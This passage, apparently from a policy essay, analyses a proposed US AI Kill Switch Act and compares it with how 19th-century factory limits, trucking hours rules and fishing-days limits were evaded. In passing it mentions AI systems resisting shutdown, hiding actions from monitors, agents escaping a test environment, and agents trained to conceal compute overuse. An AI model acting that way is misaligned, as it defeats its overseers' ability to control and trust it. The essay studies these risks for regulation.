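The trigger is too broad and too narrow. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include a system interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. These last three have no minimum harm, so an agent hiding one failed test from its monitor could count as an incident. The main protection against overreaction is the requirement that any action be proportionate.

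An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming" (a deliberate search for flaws) "or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". It would be clearer if the exclusion ended whenever a system acted outside its test environment.

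It is also unclear whether the bill would cover unreleased models. It applies to companies that offer a covered system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A system is covered if it was developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. However, the release and revenue tests determine which companies are covered, not which systems, so a company that sells one covered model might have to obey orders about another that it keeps for itself.

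The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If officials applied it to each model separately, the law would not cover a model launched in January until the following January, and by then its maker might have replaced it. The Secretary could fix both problems, because the bill calls for updated definitions within 90 days of enactment.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower, since the Secretary may issue an order only after an incident. Evidence of a credible risk matters only in a separate part of the bill, on the safeguards companies may have to build in advance.

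Those safeguards include useful graded measures. A company might slow a model's responses, reduce the compute it uses, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or move customers to an earlier version. For example, it might cut a suspect model from 200,000 chips to 20,000 while its engineers looked for the fault. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out any order itself, because the bill doesn't give the department access to the company's servers.

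None of this would enforce an operating limit as the bill stands. A company that used twice its permitted research compute would not have caused a covered incident, and the bill doesn't explicitly require it to maintain the ability to stop a training run. A drafter could add triggers for exceeding the limit by more than the known measurement error and for refusing an inspector. Officials could act on these quickly because neither requires anyone to judge how dangerous a model is.

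The fines are also too low. A company that defies an emergency order faces up to $20 million a day, but the company in the earlier example earns $164 million a day. Defying the order for a year would cost it at most $7.3 billion, or 12% of its turnover, so it would rather pay than shut down. A lawsuit by the Attorney General is a stronger threat, because a company that disobeys a court order risks much more than a fixed fine. The bill also forgives violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery. A company whose off switch failed might therefore have a month to repair it.

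The bill sets no test for restarting a model and no end date for its stop orders. The order should state from the start what fault the company must fix and what evidence will show that it has done so, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. For example, independent evaluators might first reproduce the fault, then confirm that it no longer occurs in the repaired model. The company could run the model on a tenth of its usual chips for two weeks before returning to full use. The order would lapse after 30 days unless the Secretary renewed it and published the reasons.

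The European Commission, by contrast, doesn't have to wait for an incident. It can begin with a formal dialogue in which the developer offers commitments that the Commission may then make binding. If that fails, it can require changes to the model, restrict it or withdraw it from the EU. This sequence gives companies more chance to correct mistakes, but it suits a risk that develops over months better than a group of agents that has just escaped. Withdrawal would also leave the model running everywhere else.

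### Captured inspectors, leaked secrets and misuse of the stop power

Inspectors may become too close to the companies they inspect, because they share an office with the staff, depend on them for explanations and may hope to work there. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that experts worried about companies choosing their own reviewers. Anthropic gave up much of that control in its final terms with METR, which suggests that public pressure and hard bargaining helped.

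Rotating inspectors reduces the danger but wastes expertise, because an inspector may need months to understand a company's systems. If inspectors served three-year terms and a third of them left each year, most of the team would always know the company. A second team, with no regular contact with the company, could repeat a random sample of the first team's checks. If it kept finding breaches the first team had missed, the inspectorate would know something was wrong without having to prove anyone's motives.

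Companies have good reason to worry that inspections could expose their secrets. A person familiar with the laboratories told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be necessary for judging a model's risks. Anthropic considers details of its compute and training commercially sensitive, and an inspector would need those details to enforce a compute cap. But the inspector doesn't need the model's weights and rarely needs its design. Excluding both from inspections would keep the most valuable material from a careless or dishonest inspector.

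Under the AI Kill Switch Act, nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws. This would protect secrets, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether officials had acted on what they knew. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a better compromise for published reports, because the company can remove details in defined categories and the evaluator can object in public.

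The power to stop AI systems could do great harm if misused. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials are far more likely to misuse it than to stop a cyberattack in time. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when.

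Thierer is probably right that a government order would come too late to stop an attack that lasts minutes. But an order could still have mattered in July, when OpenAI's agents were at work for days. His worry about misuse is also reasonable. The bill makes the Secretary consult two other officials, but all three serve the same president, who might want to punish a company that had criticised him. An order also stays in force while the company appeals. If officials wrongly shut down every model at the $60 billion company, it would lose about $1.2 billion in the week before the Secretary had to answer its petition.

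Suspending the order during an appeal would protect the company but let a dangerous system run for the same week. A better rule would let officials issue an order alone but require a judge's approval to extend it beyond seven days. Officials would also be less tempted to shut everything down if they had tested the smaller measures in advance. Regular drills could show whether reducing a model's compute works as intended and which hospitals or power companies would need a backup.

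Thierer also fears that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. Keeping them liable for the harm they cause would preserve some of that competition. Amodei wants any new law to leave liability intact, so that a company that passed every inspection could still have to pay damages if it failed to take reasonable care.

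## How limits on factory, driving and fishing hours were evaded and enforced

Governments limited the running hours of mills, lorries and fishing boats long before anyone proposed such limits for AI. Operators in each trade competed with others who might break the rules, and inspectors, courts and researchers recorded how operators responded.

### The first factory inspectors

According to UK Parliament, the British Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from working in textile mills, and limited those aged nine to 13 to eight hours a day and those aged 13 to 18 to 12 hours. *Factory Act Legislation* says earlier factory laws had achieved almost nothing. The 1833 Act did better because it created four inspectors who answered to the Home Office.

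Four inspectors could not watch every mill. Leonard Horner, whose account appears in Senior's *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837), had 1,289 factories in his district and would have needed more than four years to see them all, even if he visited one every working day. His assistants could enter schoolrooms and counting-houses but not the rooms where the machines ran.

Courts had convicted one mill owner in eleven by the time of the inspectors' reports for 1835. Lord Ashley, who led the campaign for shorter hours, thought the figure would have been higher if fewer local magistrates had had ties to the trade. Fines were small. A return of prosecutions in The National Archives' *Source 2* lists a Burnley man who paid a £3 fine and £1 in costs for employing two young people without surgeons' certificates. He escaped another summons by paying costs, "in consideration of the state of trade".

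Those certificates were the weakest part of the Act. A child of 13 could legally work four hours a day longer than a child of 12, so parents and owners both gained by overstating a child's age. Horner believed that at least half the children certified as 13 were younger. The false certificates hurt owners who obeyed the Act. One Manchester manager told Horner he would have employed twice as many children on short hours, but they left for mills that still gave them full-time work.

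The Factory Act of 1844 let only specially appointed surgeons certify ages, according to Spartacus Educational's *1844 Factory Act*. Owners and parents could no longer choose a surgeon who would accept whatever age they gave.

### Senior's last hour

Nassau Senior, a well-known economist and Oxford professor who sided with the mill owners, toured the Manchester mills in 1837 and concluded that a ten-hour day would be "utterly ruinous". In his example, a mill with £100,000 of capital runs for 11½ hours a day and sells £115,000 of goods a year, so each of the day's 23 half-hours accounts for £5,000 of sales. Senior reasoned that the first 20 half-hours replace the capital, the next covers wear and tear, and the last two provide the whole net profit of £10,000. He argued that closing the mill an hour earlier would therefore eliminate the profit.

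Senior's calculation fails because a mill that closes earlier also uses less cotton. DeLong explains in *Senior's 'last hour'* that Senior overlooked that shorter hours require less working capital. Marx had made a similar objection in *Capital Volume One*. In Senior's own example, materials and wages cost about £100,000 a year. Cutting one hour lowers sales by £10,000, but it also lowers these costs by about £8,700 if hourly wages stay the same, so profit drops from £10,000 to about £8,700. If wages were, say, a quarter of these costs and the owner paid the same for the shorter day, profit would still be about £6,500.

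Owners also said that foreign rivals would take their customers. Senior estimated that three quarters of British cotton production was sold abroad, and he expected that Britain could never win back that market if it lost it. He had met one owner who was preparing to move to the Tyrol if Parliament let Horner's assistants walk freely through the mills. Even Horner, who rejected much of what the owners had told Senior, agreed that a ten-hour day would be disastrous.

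Opponents of a ten-hour limit for women and young people predicted that production would fall by a sixth and that capital would leave the country. Parliament nevertheless passed the limit in 1847, and it took effect the following year. In March 1850 Ashley told the House of Commons that exports of cotton cloth had risen by nearly 13% between 1845–46 and 1848–49, as Hansard's *House Of Commons* records. Owners were also building new mills.

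Ashley, the law's main champion, chose a different pair of earlier years for his comparison of yarn exports. Many mills were also evading the limit by then. His figures refute the forecast of ruin, but they don't show that a fully enforced limit would have cost nothing.

Owners made up much of the lost time by running their machines faster. In one mill's spinning department, Ashley said, cutting working time by a sixth reduced the work done by only a tenth. Output per hour had therefore risen by 8%.

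Mills in the Scottish Borders ran mainly on water power, and their MP complained that they could not speed up beyond what the river allowed, according to Hansard's *Factories Bill*. They had stayed in business by running for up to 15 hours a day with workers in shifts. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, admitted that a general law might affect some districts more than others, but he rejected the MP's amendment because it would have permitted shifts throughout the country.

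### How relays hid overwork

The ten-hour law limited how long women and young people could work but not when, so owners could spread the ten hours over any part of the 15 between 5:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. R. W. Cooke-Taylor, a later factory inspector, called this a "fatal defect", as quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act*. Owners used relays, sending workers in and out at different times to keep the machines running.

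In March 1849 Horner inspected a mill with 335 women and young people. He found that 213 had started at 6 a.m. and were still at work at 7:30 p.m., 13½ hours later. They had an hour and a half for meals, and the owner also sent them out at other times, for example from 11 to 1 or from 2 to 4. A worker sent out for two hours therefore worked exactly ten hours.

An inspector who saw a girl at her machine in the evening couldn't tell whether she had taken those two hours off. To prove a breach, he would have had to follow her all day, and perhaps to a second mill. An owner with more than 1,000 workers told Horner that he could cheat even an inspector who lived on the premises.

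The inspectors thought relays were illegal, but magistrates in different towns gave contradictory rulings. Owners argued that relays were the only way to preserve Britain's industrial supremacy under a ten-hour law, according to a chapter of Marx's *Capital* reproduced by Bibliomania. In August 1848, after many petitions from owners, Grey advised inspectors against prosecuting. The Court of Exchequer later ruled for the owners. Its judges had no doubt that Parliament had meant ten consecutive hours but thought the wording too weak to require it, according to a later debate in Hansard.

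Parliament solved the problem in 1850 by setting when the working day could start and end. Women and young people could work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals, according to The Peel Web. In return, owners got an extra half-hour of work a day. Some of Ashley's supporters accused him of deserting them by accepting the longer day, but the new rule was much easier to enforce. An inspector who found a woman at her loom at 7 p.m. didn't need a record of the rest of her day to show that the mill had broken the law. Anyone passing a lighted mill in the evening could also suspect a violation.

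The fixed day left out children under 13, who could work 6½ hours in either the morning or the afternoon. Owners who wanted to keep adult men at work until 8:30 p.m. started the children after lunch so that they could help the men. On 15 July 1850, 3,742 children in 257 factories were working this way. *The Industrial Revolution* notes that the 1850 Act still allowed this, and Parliament closed the gap only in 1853.

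Some owners hid the evidence. In May 1850, as Horner approached a mill at Earby in Yorkshire, he saw one of the owners running towards it from the house. He found nothing wrong, but a few days later he received an anonymous letter saying that the owner had hidden the under-age children in the privies, according to Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors*. Horner's colleague went back with a police superintendent.

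### Whether the Factory Acts worked

Historians disagree about how much the Acts achieved. Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, credits the inspectors with making factory regulation a success without ruining the economy. A. E. Peacock argued in 1984 that the prosecutions had been successful, and Bartrip responded in *Success or failure?* (1985).

It is harder to show that the Acts reduced child labour. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), concluded that new machinery reduced the demand for children's work while rising family incomes reduced the supply. Cafe Hayek is a free-market blog, but newer research gives Nardinelli's view some support. In *Child labour and industrialization*, the historian Xuesheng You (2025) linked children's age certificates and school records to the 1851 census and found that the census had missed about a third of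 the children working in factories, and that the early Acts had not reduced their number quickly or effectively.

This is consistent with the evidence on relays, because inspectors could stop a mill from keeping a 14-year-old until 8 p.m. without reducing the number of children who worked there by day.

### Electronic logs for American truckers

American truck drivers may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day and must then take at least ten hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). The rule exists because tired drivers have more crashes. For decades drivers could record their hours on paper, which made overwork easy to hide. In December 2017 the federal government began requiring electronic logs. It expected the logs to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to FreightWaves.

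The researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this prediction using federal inspection and crash records. Small firms and self-employed drivers had been less likely to adopt electronic logs voluntarily, so the new rule changed more for them than for large firms. If the logs prevented crashes, small firms' safety records should have improved relative to those of large firms. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD adoption fails to reduce number of truck accidents* describes this comparison.

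Electronic logs made truck drivers obey the hours limit more often. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the most serious hours violations fell by about 36% soon after the rule requiring the logs took effect, and by more than 50% once officials enforced it strictly. But crashes among small firms and self-employed drivers did not fall, and rose relative to those of large firms, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Mandate, FMCSA and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

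Citations for speeding and other unsafe driving suggest why. They rose for firms of every size, but most for small and medium-sized firms that had not used electronic logs before, according to Overdrive's *Study*. In FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Scott said the rule had reduced productivity, so drivers had to try to work faster. For example, a driver who used to cover 600 miles in 12 hours, averaging 50 miles an hour, would have to average about 55 to cover the same distance in 11 hours.

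The size of the harm is uncertain. The Truckers Report's *Whoops, ELD mandate actually increases accidents, unsafe driving behavior, says report* quotes the study's early estimate of 2,290 to 3,266 extra accidents a year. Walton College of Business' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* says only that small firms' crashes may have increased.

An earlier federal test had suggested the opposite. Trucks with electronic logs had 53% fewer driving-hours violations and an 11.7% lower crash rate than those without, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. But the test covered only 11 firms, mostly larger ones, before the devices were compulsory. Firms that chose to install them may already have been more careful about safety or given their drivers more realistic schedules. The later study is better evidence of what happens when a government makes unwilling firms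 use the devices.

Electronic logs fixed the problem of false records but left drivers with the same deliveries to make in less time. The researchers urged regulators to reconsider the rule. A regulator that kept it could also address the pressure to hurry, for example by penalising firms that set schedules their drivers can't meet at legal speeds.

### Days at sea and better boats

Some governments protect fish by limiting the number of days that boats may spend at sea. The catch depends on more than days:

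catch = catchability × days at sea × fish stock

Catchability is the share of the stock that a boat catches in a day. Owners can raise it with stronger engines, better nets and electronic equipment for finding fish. *Technological development in fisheries management* estimates that such improvements raise catchability by an average of 3.2% a year, an increase that fisheries managers often ignore. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly examined more than 50 studies and found an average increase of 2% a year, according to SeafoodSource's *Study*. At that rate, ten boats can catch as much after 35 years as 20 could at the start.

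If a government allows each boat 200 days a year and boats' fishing power grows by 3.2% a year, then after ten years those 200 days would put as much pressure on fish stocks as 274 days did at the start. To keep fishing pressure constant, the government would have to cut the allowance to 146 days, or to 164 if growth were 2%.

These are general averages and don't come from one particular days-at-sea scheme. Owners would buy some of the equipment even without a limit on days at sea, because it helps them catch more on any day. But when a boat can't stay out longer, catching more per day becomes one of the few ways to earn more.

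This evasion is hard to notice because nobody has to break a rule or falsify a record. It shows up as a catch that holds steady while the stock shrinks. If catchability grew by 3.2% a year and a boat's catch per day was the same after ten years, the stock would have fallen by 27%, but a manager who looked only at the catch would see no decline.

Palomares and Pauly therefore distinguish nominal effort, such as the number of boats, from effective effort, which accounts for what the boats can do. They propose an equation managers can use to estimate the difference, according to UBC. Unlike the fixed working day of 1850, this remedy requires managers to keep measuring the boats and adjusting the limit.

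### Lessons for limits on AI

In all three trades, operators got more work out of the hours they were allowed. AI companies can do this much faster, by running more copies of a system, speeding up the copies or improving their algorithms. A fishing fleet whose catchability grew by 3.2% a year would need about 40 years to match the 3.5-fold gain that better algorithms may give AI companies in a single year.

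Speeding drivers also show that a time limit can make each hour more dangerous. A company that could run its research agents for only 12 hours a day might tell them to skip tests to fit in more experiments, and its recorded hours would still comply with the rule. A regulator should therefore count problems such as failed safeguards and serious errors found in review, and compare companies that the limit restricts heavily with those it barely affects, as Scott and his colleagues did with trucking firms.

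The certificates and paper logs were unreliable because the people who benefited from false records controlled what was written in them. Appointed surgeons and electronic logs reduced that control. Recorders on a data centre's network cables could do something similar for AI, though they can't show whether a job counts as research.

The fixed working day suggests a way to make a cap on research easier to check. Suppose a company with a million chips may use 15% of them for capabilities research. Under an ordinary cap, an auditor who finds a research job has to add up all the others to know whether the company has broken the rule. If the company had to keep such research on 150,000 named chips, a single research job on any of the other 850,000 would be a breach. The company would lose some flexibility, so a regulator could offer a slightly larger allowance in return, as Parliament did with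 the extra half-hour. The auditor would still have to recognise research, which is harder than seeing whether a woman is at work in a factory.

### Where AI differs from mills, lorries and boats

A company that has to leave expensive chips idle has a stronger complaint than Senior's mill owners had, because it pays for the chips whether or not they run. In Senior's example, almost all the costs fall when the mill closes earlier. If a data centre had the same £115,000 of sales and £10,000 of profit, but £80,000 of fixed costs and only £25,000 of costs that vary with its hours, losing one hour in 11½ would cut its profit to about £2,200. These figures are illustrative, but they give a reason to prefer limits that let a company move its chips to other work over limits that make it switch them off.

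Human endurance also limited working hours, even where enforcement was weak. A driver who falsified a log still had to sleep eventually, but AI agents can run day and night.

Mill workers could tell an inspector how long they had worked, as the anonymous letter from Earby shows, and they had their own reasons to complain. An AI agent may have no information about what other copies did, and the company that trains it could train it to conceal overuse. The company's engineers can still testify, but only a few may be overseeing thousands of agents.

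Copies of an AI system are also much easier to add than workers. The 1833 Act allowed owners to employ two sets of children for eight hours each, but inspectors reported in 1835 that this was difficult to arrange because there weren't enough children, according to *Factory bill*. An AI company can start a second set of agents as soon as it has free chips.

Capital did not flee Britain as predicted, but that offers little reassurance that AI work would stay in a country that limits it. An owner who wanted to leave for the Tyrol had to build a mill and find workers there, while his British machines stood idle or went to a rival. An AI company with chips in another country can move a computing job there in seconds.
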